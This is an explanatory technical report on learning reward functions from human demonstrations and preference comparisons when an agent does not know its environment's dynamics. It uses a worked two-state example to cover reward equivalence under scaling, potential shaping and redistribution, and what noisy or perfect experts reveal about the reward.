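# Learning a reward function from human data when the environment's dynamics are unknown

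## What is given, and what has to be learned?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error to collect as much as it can of a numerical score, the reward. The reward is easy to write down for a board game but hard to write down for a household chore. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot cleaning a table. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula that roughly fits the chore will often produce behaviour that scores well but that nobody wanted. Reward learning instead infers the reward from human data, most often demonstrations of good behaviour or judgements about which of two behaviours is better.

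Many methods for learning a reward function from human data assume that the learner already knows how its environment responds to each action. A robot new to a building does not know this, and neither does a program operating unfamiliar software. Such a learner has to find out both what people want and how its environment works, and it can learn the second only by acting in that environment.

### The decision problem

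The usual formal model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, define it by six ingredients:

- a set S of states, the situations in which the agent can find itself;
- a set A of actions;
- the dynamics T(s' | s, a), the probability that the agent reaches state s' after taking action a in state s;
- the initial state distribution d0(s), the probability that an episode begins in state s;
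- the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 by which each further step's reward is multiplied;
- the reward R(s, a, s') for taking action a in state s and arriving in s'.

"Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. The reward R(s, a, s') depends on the whole transition, including the next state. Some works, such as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026), use a reward that depends only on the state and action. Under fixed dynamics, the two forms can give the same expected rewards, since one can average R(s, a, s') over the possible next states. But that average depends on the dynamics and changes when they change, so R(s, a, s') is safer when the dynamics are unknown.

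A policy π(a | s) specifies how likely the agent is to take each action in each state. Following it produces a trajectory, a sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂ and so on. The return of a trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards:

G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

With γ below 1 this sum stays finite even if the trajectory never ends. An agent that earns at most 1 per step cannot collect more than 1/(1 − γ) in total. (Some of the literature works instead with episodes of limited length and no discounting.)

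The remaining definitions all concern expected returns. The value Vπ(s) is the expected return of an agent that starts in s and follows π. The Q-function Qπ(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a and follows π from then on. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, link them by the Bellman equations:

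Qπ(s, a) = Σ T(s' | s, a) · [R(s, a, s') + γVπ(s')], summing over next states s'

Vπ(s) = Σ π(a | s) · Qπ(s, a), summing over actions a

The advantage Aπ(s, a) = Qπ(s, a) − Vπ(s) is how much better or worse action a is than what the policy does on average in state s. An optimal policy has the highest expected return when starting states are drawn from d0. Several policies can be optimal, but they share one optimal value function V⋆, one Q⋆ and one A⋆. In each state, the optimal advantage A⋆ is zero for the best actions and negative for all others.

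### A two-state example

Consider an example with two states, 1 and 2, and two actions, stay and move. The discount factor is 0.9. The reward is 1 whenever the next state is 2, and 0 otherwise. Stay always keeps the agent in its current state. Move takes the agent to the other state with probability p and otherwise leaves it where it was. We assume p is 1 unless stated otherwise.

The best plan is to get to state 2 and stay there. Staying in state 2 earns 1 at every step, so V⋆(2) = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Moving from state 1 earns 1 and puts the agent in state 2, so V⋆(1) = 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. The worse action in each state earns 0 and leaves the agent in state 1, so its value is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 if the agent acts optimally afterwards.

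| State | Action | Next state | Reward | Q⋆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stay | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| 1 | move | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | stay | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | move | 1 | 0 | 9 |

One mistake in either state therefore lowers the return by exactly 1. The best achievable return is 10 wherever the episode begins, so it doesn't depend on the initial state distribution.

That changes when move succeeds only with probability p, even though the reward function stays the same. State 2 is still worth 10, but the value of state 1 solves V⋆(1) = p × 10 + (1 − p) × 0.9 × V⋆(1), which gives 10p/(0.1 + 0.9p). This is about 9.1 at p = 0.5 and about 5.3 at p = 0.1. At p = 0 the agent can never leave state 1, so the value of that state is 0 and the agent's choice of action there no longer matters.

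### What the learner has to find out

An MDP without reward, written MDP\R, has all six ingredients except R. Gleave and colleagues describe reward learning as the problem of learning R from human data, given an MDP\R. They add that the learner typically knows only the states, the actions and the discount factor exactly, and can observe d0 and T only by interacting with the environment.

In the example, such a learner is given the two states, the two actions and γ = 0.9. It is not given the effect of stay (which keeps it in place), how often move fails, where episodes tend to begin, or which state is worth reaching (state 2).

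The agent can learn most of this through practice. If it tries the move action 20 times in state 1 and arrives in state 2 on 15 of those occasions, it can estimate p at 0.75, and further attempts will make the estimate more precise. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) estimates the dynamics by this kind of counting. But the environment provides no reward, so the agent can learn only from people that state 2 is better than state 1.

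The dynamics may be equally unknown in ordinary reinforcement learning, but the problem is easier in one respect. As Christiano and colleagues note, the environment supplies a reward with each observation, and the agent can improve by trial and error alone.

Inverse reinforcement learning is the classic way of inferring a reward from behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined the task as extracting a reward function from observed optimal behaviour, and noted that a large set of rewards fits the same behaviour. Lindner and colleagues observe that most algorithms for the task assume the transition model is known. This makes the problem much easier, because the learner can compute Q⋆ for any candidate reward and check whether the expert's actions are optimal. A weaker assumption is that the learner has a generative model, a simulator that samples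 the next state for any state and action the learner chooses. Lindner and colleagues consider even this unrealistic for many applications, and study a learner that has to reach a state before it can try actions there.

In the paper's illustration, an agent stands at the start of four paths, each leading to a different object, and an expert recommends one. The expert may prefer the treasure to the carrot but still not recommend the path to the treasure, because the treasure is very hard to reach. So the recommendation alone does not show what the expert values. The same problem arises in the two-state example. If an expert who always acts optimally stays in state 1 forever, that is evidence that the expert does not prefer state 2 when p = 1, but not when p = 0, because the move action would then have changed nothing.

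*Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments* (2013) already addressed learning from demonstrations without a formula for the dynamics or a simulator to sample from. Its method approximates policies and value functions from data without estimating the dynamics. In *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025), both the transition model and the reward are unknown, but the learner has a stored set of preference data and can explore. The paper measures success by regret, which is how much less true return the learner's policy earns than an optimal one. In the two-state example, a learner that got the reward backwards, assigning it to arrival in state 1, would go to state 1 and stay there. Its true return would be 0 and its regret 10, the largest possible.

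### Demonstrations

A demonstration is a record of what a competent person did. Kang describes the data as a log of states, actions and next states with the rewards missing, and gives examples from outside robotics, such as workers choosing between job offers, physicians choosing treatments and customers redeeming coupons. Learning a reward from such a log requires a model of how the expert's choices depend on the reward. People are inconsistent, so the simplest model, in which the expert always acts optimally, could rule out the true reward because of a single mistake. A common alternative is the entropy-regularised policy, which maximises the expected discounted sum of R plus α times the entropy of the policy in each state. Entropy, −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s), measures the policy's randomness, and α sets the weight on entropy relative to reward.

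The solution has a simple form. In any one state the expert picks action probabilities that maximise the average Q-value plus α times the entropy. Setting the derivative to zero makes the logarithm of each probability equal to the action's Q-value divided by α, plus a constant that is the same for all actions. Writing β for 1/α, this gives

π(a | s) = exp(βQβ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQβ(s, b)), summing over all actions b

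Here Qβ is the "soft" Q-function, which obeys the first Bellman equation above with the value of the next state replaced by (1/β) log Σ exp(βQβ(s', b)), a smoothed maximum. The expert hardly ever errs when β is large and acts almost at random when β is near zero. In the two-state example with p = 1, the soft value is the same in both states, so the gap in Qβ between the better and the worse action is again exactly 1. The expert therefore takes the better action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β)), which is 73 per cent at β = 1 and more than 99 per cent at β = 5.

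Economists have long used the same model under the name dynamic discrete choice. In their version, the person maximises reward plus a private random shock to each option. Kang proves that the two versions predict the same behaviour when the shocks are suitably scaled, so one cannot tell from the log whether the expert was randomising or responding to something unrecorded. Both versions also depend on the dynamics, because Qβ averages over next states according to their probabilities under T. Inferring rewards from observed choices therefore requires some knowledge of T.

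### Comparisons

Many tasks are hard to demonstrate but easy to judge. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, people watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and marked which clip they preferred, or that the two were equally good. The learner fits a reward to the answers, the agent trains on that reward, and its new behaviour supplies the next clips. The step from answers to rewards rests on the Bradley–Terry model, under which the log-odds of preferring one trajectory fragment to another are proportional to the difference between their returns G₁ and G₂:

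P(fragment 1 preferred) = exp(βG₁) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(G₁ − G₂)))

As before, β measures how consistent the person is, and many papers set it to 1. Fitting means choosing the reward that makes the recorded answers most probable, which is the same as minimising the cross-entropy between predicted and actual answers. Christiano and colleagues compare the result to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other.

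In the two-state example, take two fragments of two steps that both start in state 1. In the first, the agent moves and then stays, earning 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. In the second, it stays twice and earns 0. At β = 1 the model predicts that a person will prefer the first fragment 87 per cent of the time. Christiano and colleagues add up the rewards without discounting, which would make the difference 2 and the prediction 88 per cent.

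The formula does not contain T because the clip already shows which transitions happened. The learner can add up a candidate reward along the clip without knowing how likely those transitions were. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) argues against the formula's assumption that people judge clips by summed reward, and proposes that they look at how far the behaviour in a clip departs from good decision-making.

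### Where the problem arises

When a delivery robot starts work in a new building, its makers can list its motor commands and the positions it can occupy on a map, and they can pick a discount factor. They cannot know in advance which doors stick or when the corridors fill up, so the robot has to find out by trying them. The people who work there have to tell or show it whether a slow, quiet route is better than a quick one past the meeting rooms.

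Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) point out in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* that running policies on a humanoid robot is expensive or risky, and that useful comparisons need varied behaviour, some of it bad, which may be unsafe to collect. Their method takes no samples from the environment while it learns the reward. It uses preferences between imagined trajectories, many of which may be physically impossible. Each trajectory is a list of totals for a few features, such as critical cases and severity of lockdown, drawn from guessed ranges. The tests used preferences generated by a known reward function or by a language model, so it is not yet known how well people can make such comparisons. An agent that optimises the learned reward still has to deal with the environment's real dynamics.

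Language model agents that use tools meet the same problem in software. In *Agent Lightning*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) model such an agent as a decision process in which the state is a snapshot of the program's execution and an action is the whole text that the model produces in one call. They describe the transition dynamics as "usually unknown". For example, one of their agents answers questions by writing a search query and reading the passages it retrieves, and it finds out what a query returns by sending it. (The model sees only part of the snapshot, so strictly this is a partially observable process, which is harder than the MDP defined above.) According to *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), the documentation of real systems may be incomplete, outdated or unavailable, and agents then have to infer hidden rules and required parameters through interaction. *Look Before You Leap* (2026)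 adds a separate phase for this, in which the agent has no task and spends a fixed number of steps learning how its environment responds.

The reward is often missing too. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) gives the example of websites, which provide no ground-truth feedback on whether the agent did what its user wanted. A person or another model then has to judge the agent's trajectories. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested automated judges on pairs of tool-using trajectories, one preferred and one a plausible distractor, and found that the judges' accuracy fell sharply as the trajectories grew longer.

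## Which reward functions can be treated as the same?

A learner needs a reward function that leads to the same behaviour as the person's own wherever the agent will act, even if the two functions aren't identical. Which rewards qualify depends on the environment. Gleave and colleagues give the example of an environment with three states, A, B and C. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the agent has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The mistake does no harm as long as the agent can reach A, since it goes there under either reward. If it can't reach A, it goes to C, which the user likes least. So a learner may treat the two rewards as the same only if it knows that the agent can always reach A.

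Even unlimited human data may leave several reward functions possible. Skalse and colleagues consider this ambiguity harmless if all of these functions give the same result in use. When an agent will train on the learned reward, that result is usually the set of optimal policies. How much a reward can change without altering that set depends on what the learner knows about the dynamics T and the initial state distribution d0.

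### Scaling and potential shaping

Suppose the learner knows nothing about T or d0. For this case Gleave and colleagues call two bounded reward functions R_A and R_B equivalent if there are a positive number λ and a bounded function Φ of the state such that, for every s, a and s',

R_B(s, a, s') = λR_A(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Neither T nor d0 appears in this formula. A learner can apply it knowing only the states, the actions and γ.

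Multiplying by λ only changes the unit in which reward is measured. The other two terms are called potential shaping, and Φ is the potential. The agent gains γΦ(s') on the step that takes it to s' and loses Φ(s') on the next step. Rewards on the next step are discounted by a further factor of γ, so the loss exactly cancels the gain.

The relation sorts all reward functions into separate classes. Every reward function is equivalent to itself, with λ = 1 and Φ = 0. Scaling by 1/λ and using −Φ/λ as the potential turns R_B back into R_A. Two such changes in a row are equivalent to a single change of the same form.

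To see that equivalent rewards share their optimal policies, take any trajectory and add up the discounted shaping terms over its first n steps:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Everything in the middle cancels, which is why mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. As n grows, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero, because γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. The returns of the whole trajectory under the two rewards therefore satisfy

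G_B = λG_A − Φ(s₀)

A policy's expected return is the average return over the trajectories it produces. Under R_B, it is λ times the expected return under R_A, minus the average of Φ over the starting states. The policy doesn't affect where episodes start, so this average is the same for every policy. The two rewards therefore rank all policies in the same order and have the same optimal policies. This is true for every T and d0, because the equation holds for each trajectory, and T and d0 affect only how likely each trajectory is.

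In the two-state example, let Φ(1) = 0 and Φ(2) = 5, and keep λ at 1.

| Transition | Original reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 1 | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| 1 → 2 | 1 | 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 → 1 | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 | −5 |
| 2 → 2 | 1 | 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5 | 0.5 |

With p = 1, the two rewards have the same best actions, even though the shaped one gives eleven times as much for moving from state 1 to state 2 as for staying in state 2, while the original gives the same for both. Under the shaped reward, staying in state 2 is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5, and moving there from state 1 is worth 5.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 10. Staying in state 1 is worth only 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and moving out of state 2 is worth only −5 + 0.9 × 10 = 4. The optimal values of states 1 and 2 have changed from 10 and 10 to 10 and 5, but a single mistake still lowers the return by exactly 1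 in either state.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, in general, shaping lowers the value and Q-values of each state s by Φ(s) under any policy and leaves every advantage unchanged.

### Constant shifts, terminal states and γ = 1

Adding the same constant c to every reward is a special case of potential shaping. If Φ equals c/(γ − 1) in every state, the shaping term is γΦ − Φ = (γ − 1)Φ = c. In the example, adding 1 to every reward corresponds to a potential of −10 in both states and raises every value by 10.

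This no longer works if episodes can end. Skalse and colleagues require Φ to be zero in terminal states, which the agent never leaves and where it earns no more reward. Otherwise the reward for entering a terminal state would include a Φ term that no later step cancels.

Suppose the episode ends when the agent reaches state 2. Moving there from state 1 earns 1 and staying in state 1 earns 0, so moving is best. If we add 1 to the reward of every step until the episode ends, moving earns 2 in total, but staying in state 1 forever earns 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so staying is now best. The rule on terminal states excludes this shift because it would need a potential of −10 in state 2, where Φ has to be zero.

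Without discounting, γ = 1 and the formula c/(γ − 1) would divide by zero. Gleave and colleagues note that adding a constant to the reward would then make the values diverge, while adding a constant to Φ would change nothing. The telescoping sum also leaves Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), and its first term no longer shrinks toward zero as the episode goes on. If every episode reaches a terminal state with potential zero, that term is zero and the proof still holds. More generally, Gleave and colleagues say that their results extend to γ = 1 under conditions that make the returns converge.

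When episodes stop after a fixed number of steps, shaping can change the best action, whatever the discount factor, because the potential added on reaching the final state is never subtracted. For example, in a single undiscounted step from state 1, with Φ(1) = 0 and Φ(2) = −5, shaping lowers the reward for moving to state 2 from 1 to 1 − 5 = −4. Staying still earns 0, so it becomes the best action.

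### Are there other harmless changes?

Gleave and colleagues cite a converse that Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). If a function F(s, a, s') is not a potential shaping term, then there are some reward R and dynamics T for which R and R + F have no optimal policy in common.

If there are at least two actions, an F that never changes which policies are best must be potential shaping. To see this, choose R = −F/2. Adding F turns R into F/2, its opposite, so the best policies become the worst under any dynamics in which some policies collect more of F than others. Now suppose no such dynamics exist, so all policies collect the same amount of F under every T. Consider dynamics in which action b keeps the agent where it is, and action a takes it from s to s'. Taking b forever in state s collects W(s) = F(s, b, s)/(1 − γ). Taking a once and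 then b forever must collect the same, so F(s, a, s') + γW(s') = W(s). Then F(s, a, s') = W(s) − γW(s'), which is potential shaping with Φ = −W. Exchanging the two actions, and letting both keep the agent in place, covers the remaining transitions.

The order of the quantifiers matters because the theorem fixes F and then picks a reward and dynamics for which F fails, whereas a learner has one particular reward and must determine whether another will do as well. Two given rewards can have the same optimal policies under all dynamics without being equivalent.

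*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) gives a counterexample with two states. Both of its reward functions are zero except when the agent takes a particular action, *move*, in state 1. The first gives 1 if the agent then remains in state 1 and 0.5 if it reaches state 2, and the second swaps these two amounts. Whatever the dynamics, each attempt to move from state 1 earns between 0.5 and 1 on average. A policy's return under either reward function is therefore a positive constant times the discounted number of attempts it makes, so the two reward functions rank all policies alike under every T.

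The two reward functions are not equivalent, though. Both give zero reward for staying, whether the agent ends up in state 1 or state 2, so Φ must be zero in both states. No single λ scales 1 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 1.

In the report's running example, too, two rewards can have the same optimal policies under all dynamics even though no scaling and shaping turns one into the other. Suppose arriving in state 2 gives a reward of 2 instead of 1 when the agent was already in state 2. Under both the original and the changed reward, whatever the dynamics, the best action in each state is the one more likely to lead to state 2. With the changed reward and unfavourable dynamics, an agent can be better off in state 1 than in state 2, but by at most 1/1.9, about 0.53, which is less than the reward of at least 1 for arriving in state 2.

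*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves a converse for a given pair of rewards under a stronger condition. The two rewards agree on every comparison between lotteries over trajectories with the same starting state exactly when they differ only by positive scaling and potential shaping. The lotteries can use any probabilities, including ones that no policy could produce under any dynamics.

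The proof treats the return as a utility. If two utilities rank all lotteries the same way, one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, and these changes to the return correspond to scaling and shaping the reward. The extra lotteries distinguish the counterexample's two rewards. An agent that attempts to move can't choose whether the attempt succeeds, but lotteries allow a comparison between a trajectory where the attempt succeeds and one where it fails.

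Skalse and Abate do not determine exactly which reward functions give the same ranking of policies under all dynamics. For a learner that doesn't know the dynamics, reward equivalence is therefore a safe criterion, though it is sometimes stricter than necessary.

### Simpler reward functions

The class shrinks further if the reward can depend only on the state. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) study a person whose unknown state-only reward θ stays the same across many tasks. Each task adds its own known reward, such as a bonus for parking the car. The tasks share their states, actions and discount factor, but their dynamics and starting states may differ. Two candidates θ and θ' are behaviourally equivalent, meaning they lead to the same optimal policies in every possible task, if and only if they differ by a constant (Proposition 1).

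Potential shaping is ruled out because γΦ(s') − Φ(s) depends on both states in the transition unless Φ is constant. Scaling is ruled out because the added task rewards do not scale with θ. For example, if θ assigns rewards of 0 to state 1 and 1 to state 2, then doubling it gives θ', which assigns 0 and 2. A task that adds 1.5 for being in state 1 brings the totals to 1.5 and 1 under θ, but 1.5 and 2 under θ'. An agent that can reach and remain in either state should therefore settle in state 1 under θ and state 2 under θ'. Without the added task rewards, doubling θ would not change the optimal behavior.

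Amin and colleagues remove the constant by fixing the reward of one reference state at zero. In the two-state example, the only number left to learn is how much better state 2 is than state 1. This simplification requires the true reward to depend only on the state, so it can't include a penalty for the move action itself, for example.

With rewards of the form R(s, a), shaping again requires a constant Φ if the dynamics are unknown. If the dynamics T are known, one can add γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s) for any Φ, because the expectation over s' leaves a reward that depends only on s and a. Skalse and Abate point this out in both papers. So even in this simpler setting, more rewards count as the same when the dynamics are known.

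### What changes when the dynamics are known

Here the reward has the form R(s, a, s') and the learner knows T. The Bellman equation for the Q-function depends on the reward only through its average over next states. Skalse and colleagues use the term S'-redistribution for a change to the reward that preserves this average for every state and action. Such a change can move reward from one possible next state to another, and it can change the reward of an impossible transition by any amount, since that transition has probability zero.

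Take the example with p = 0.8. Moving from state 1 pays 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, an average of 0.8. Now replace these two rewards with −11 for success and 48 for failure. The average is 0.8 × (−11) + 0.2 × 48 = 0.8, as before. The optimal value of state 1 is about 9.76, which is worth 8.78 after one step of discounting, and state 2 is worth 10, or 9 after discounting. The Q-value of moving from state 1 is

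- 0.8 × (1 + 9) + 0.2 × (0 + 8.78) = 9.76 with the original reward;
- 0.8 × (−11 + 9) + 0.2 × (48 + 8.78) = 9.76 with the new one.

Every other Q-value also stays the same, under every policy. Skalse and colleagues prove that two rewards give a policy the same Q-function exactly when they differ by S'-redistribution. The agent has no way to fail on purpose while p is 0.8, even though the new reward appears to favor failing. At any other p the two averages differ, which matters when a learned reward has to work under new dynamics.

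Skalse and Abate (2023) show that, if the agent can reach every state, two rewards rank all policies the same way in a given environment exactly when some combination of scaling, shaping and S'-redistribution turns one into the other. It matters in practice that a learned reward preserves this full ranking, and not only the best policies, because training often stops short of an optimal policy, as Skalse and colleagues mention.

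If only the optimal policies matter, there is more freedom still. Skalse and colleagues define an optimality-preserving transformation of R₁ as a change to a reward R₂ for which some function Ψ of the state satisfies

E[R₂(s, a, s') + γΨ(s')] ≤ Ψ(s) for every s and a,

with equality exactly when a is an optimal action under R₁. The expectation is over next states s' under T. Here Ψ plays the role of the new optimal value function. One may choose it freely, give each action that was optimal just enough reward to reach Ψ(s), and give every other action any smaller amount. The optimal actions stay optimal, but the cost of each mistake can be anything above zero.

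In the example with p = 1, if Ψ stays at 10 in both states, the two best actions must each give a reward of 1. Suppose staying in state 1 gives 0.9, so that this mistake lowers the return by only 0.1, and moving out of state 2 gives −19, so that this mistake lowers it by 20. The optimal policy is still to go to state 2 and stay there, but the ranking of other policies has changed. Starting in state 1, an agent that always moves now gets a return of about −85 instead of about 5.3, while one that never moves gets 9 instead of 0. An agent that learned imperfectly from this reward could end up with a policy that ranks near the bottom under the original reward.

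Lastly, some transitions may be unreachable, meaning that no possible trajectory from the starting states includes them. For instance, if p = 0 and every episode begins in state 1, the agent never reaches state 2, so the rewards for leaving it or staying there don't affect any policy's return. Skalse and colleagues call a change that lets the reward vary freely on a chosen set of transitions, such as these, a mask.

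Some of these changes are special cases of others. A mask of impossible transitions is an S'-redistribution, and S'-redistribution, positive scaling and potential shaping are all optimality-preserving transformations. A mask of unreachable transitions is not always optimality-preserving, because it may change which action would be best in a state that the agent never visits. When the agent can reach every state, the only unreachable transitions are impossible ones, so the mask is an S'-redistribution.

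| Change to the reward | What it preserves | What the learner must know |
|---|---|---|
| Positive scaling and potential shaping | The ranking of all policies, for every T and d0 | γ |
| The same plus S'-redistribution | The ranking of all policies under one T | γ and T |
| Optimality-preserving transformation | The optimal actions under one T | γ, T and which actions are optimal |
| Mask of unreachable transitions | The return of every policy from the given starting states | Which transitions can occur from those states |

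### How much is left to learn?

One can measure how much knowing the dynamics matters by counting dimensions. The reward in the two-state example consists of 8 numbers, one for each combination of state, action and next state. Potential shaping has two free choices, Φ(1) and Φ(2), which leaves 6 dimensions, and ignoring the overall scale leaves 5. A learner that doesn't know the dynamics therefore has to determine 5 dimensions to find the right equivalence class.

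If it knows T, S'-redistribution reduces the 8 numbers to 4 averages, one for each state and action. Shaping again removes 2 and scale removes 1, leaving a single dimension. In general, a reward function has |S|²|A| numbers, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. With known dynamics, as Skalse and Abate show, |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions remain before one removes the scale. For rewards of the form R(s, a) the gap is narrower:

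| Case | Numbers in the reward | Left with T unknown | Left with T known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two states, two actions, R(s, a, s') | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Two states, two actions, R(s, a) | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 100 states, four actions, R(s, a, s') | 40,000 | 39,899 | 299 |

The one remaining dimension in the example has a simple meaning. Let p = 1, and take the plan of moving in state 1 and staying in state 2. Let u be the gain from staying in state 1 once before returning to the plan, and v the gain from moving out of state 2 once before returning to it. With known dynamics, these two numbers capture everything about the reward that affects the ranking of policies. The original reward has u = v = −1. Positive scaling multiplies both by the same factor, so only the direction of the pair (u, v) matters, and the possible directions form a circle. (The exception is u = v = 0, when all policies are equally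 good.)

Choosing one action in each state gives four possible policies, and each is the unique best policy on one arc of this circle, with ties where the arcs meet. The plan above is best on the quarter where u and v are both negative, and the original reward lies in the middle of that quarter. The altered reward, with penalties of 0.1 and 20 for mistakes, has u = −0.1 and v = −20, so it lies on the same arc, close to one end. Knowing which policy is optimal identifies the arc but not the reward's position on it. Whether human data can locate the reward more precisely depends on the kind of data.

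With unknown dynamics, the learner also needs to know what people think of transitions that may never happen. At p = 1, four of the example's eight rewards belong to impossible transitions, such as choosing to stay in state 1 and arriving in state 2. A learner that knows the dynamics can give these four rewards any values, but one that doesn't has to learn them, because it can't rule out that these transitions are common.

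The count of 5 is slightly too strict for a learner that cares only about optimal policies, since some rewards outside the equivalence class would also give the right ones. In the example, the original reward for moving from one state to another is the same whichever action was taken. Any acceptable substitute must share this property, or it would break a tie that should remain under dynamics where both actions have identical effects. This fixes four of the five dimensions exactly. The fifth, the reward for arriving in state 2 from state 2 relative to arriving there from state 1, can vary over a range.

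When the dynamics are unknown, fewer reward functions are therefore acceptable, and the learner has more to learn. In the two-state example, it must learn five dimensions of the reward from people. It would need to learn only one if it first found out how its actions work and could rely on that not changing.

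## What do demonstrations reveal about the reward?

Suppose a learner has watched a person for so long that it knows their policy, meaning exactly how often they take each action in each state. It still has to work out how much of the reward this policy determines. Skalse and colleagues model any source of human data as a function f, which takes a reward function R and returns the data that a person with that reward would produce under unlimited observation. For an expert who never errs, f(R) is an optimal policy. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), the learner cannot distinguish R₁ from R₂ with any amount of such data. The ambiguity of a data source is the set of changes to the reward that leave f(R) the same.

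A task can also be written as a function g, where g(R) is what the learner wants to compute from the reward R, such as the set of optimal policies. The data are sufficient for the task if f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂), meaning that any two rewards the data cannot distinguish give the same result for the task.

All the experts below choose their actions according to Q-values, so their demonstrations are at least as ambiguous about the reward as the Q-values are. S'-redistribution leaves every Q-value unchanged, so the demonstrations can't distinguish between rewards that differ only by S'-redistribution.

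### Perfect and imperfect experts

Skalse and colleagues prove that if an expert always acts optimally, and sometimes takes each of the actions that tie for best, the expert's policy determines the reward up to optimality-preserving transformations. The learner can therefore compute an optimal policy for the same environment, but it learns nothing about how much reward each mistake loses. In the two-state example, a perfect expert behaves the same under the original reward as under the altered one from the previous section, where the two mistakes lose 0.1 and 20.

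An expert who sometimes errs reveals more about the reward than one who never does. One common model is the Boltzmann-rational expert, who takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(βA⋆(s, a)). The entropy-regularised expert is similar but uses soft Q-values, which account for the expert's own future randomness. For both models, with β known, Skalse and colleagues prove that the policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and S'-redistribution. The policy even determines the reward's scale, because doubling the reward would make mistakes rarer.

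In the example with p = 1 and β = 1, the Boltzmann-rational expert takes the better action with probability 0.731, as does the entropy-regularised expert. The shaped reward, with Φ(2) = 5, leaves the advantages at 0 and −1, so the expert behaves the same. Under the altered reward, the expert would take the better action with probability only 0.525 in state 1 and almost always in state 2.

Counting dimensions gives the same answer. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so a policy has |S|(|A| − 1) free numbers, which equals the number of dimensions left in the reward when the dynamics are known. In the example, these dimensions are the gains u and v. The perfect expert's demonstrations reveal only that both are negative, while the noisy expert's also reveal how large they are. Knowing u and v is enough to rank all policies in the same environment.

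If β is unknown, doubling the reward and halving β leaves the expert's behaviour unchanged, so the learner can recover only their product. The product still gives the correct ranking. All of this depends on the expert's mistakes following the assumed formula, and real people's mistakes may not.

### What trajectories leave out

In practice, the learner sees trajectories and has to infer the expert's policy from them. A noisy expert sometimes takes every action, so the trajectories eventually cover every state the agent can reach. Skalse and colleagues show that learning from these trajectories, instead of from the policy itself, then adds only one ambiguity, which is that the rewards of unreachable transitions could take any value.

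A perfect expert may avoid some reachable states. The demonstrations then barely constrain the reward in those states, although the rewards for entering them may have to offset their value. Suppose p = 1 and every episode begins in state 2. The expert stays there, so the learner never sees it act in state 1. The demonstrations are compatible with a reward of 100 for each step of staying in state 1, which would make that state worth 1,000, or 900 after one step of discounting, as long as the learned reward also includes a penalty of 900 for moving out of state 2. Leaving is then worth 0, less than the 10 for staying.

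An agent trained on this reward behaves well from state 2, but if an episode begins in state 1, the agent stays there and earns nothing under the true reward.

### From a policy to a reward

To compute a reward that fits a policy, the learner has to work backwards through the expert's decision. For example, the expert might be entropy-regularised, with β = 1 and a reward of the form R(s, a).

1. The policy gives the log-probabilities of the actions. In the example they are log 0.731 = −0.313 for the better action and log 0.269 = −1.313 for the worse one.
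2. The log-probabilities give the soft advantages. Taking the logarithm of the expert's formula gives log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q is the soft Q-function and V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, b)) is the soft value.
3. The dynamics connect the advantages to the reward. Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state, so

R(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s')]

The policy gives the first term, but the expectation depends on T, and V is unknown. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a reward is compatible with the policy exactly when this formula produces it for some function V of the state. The freedom to choose V is again potential shaping.

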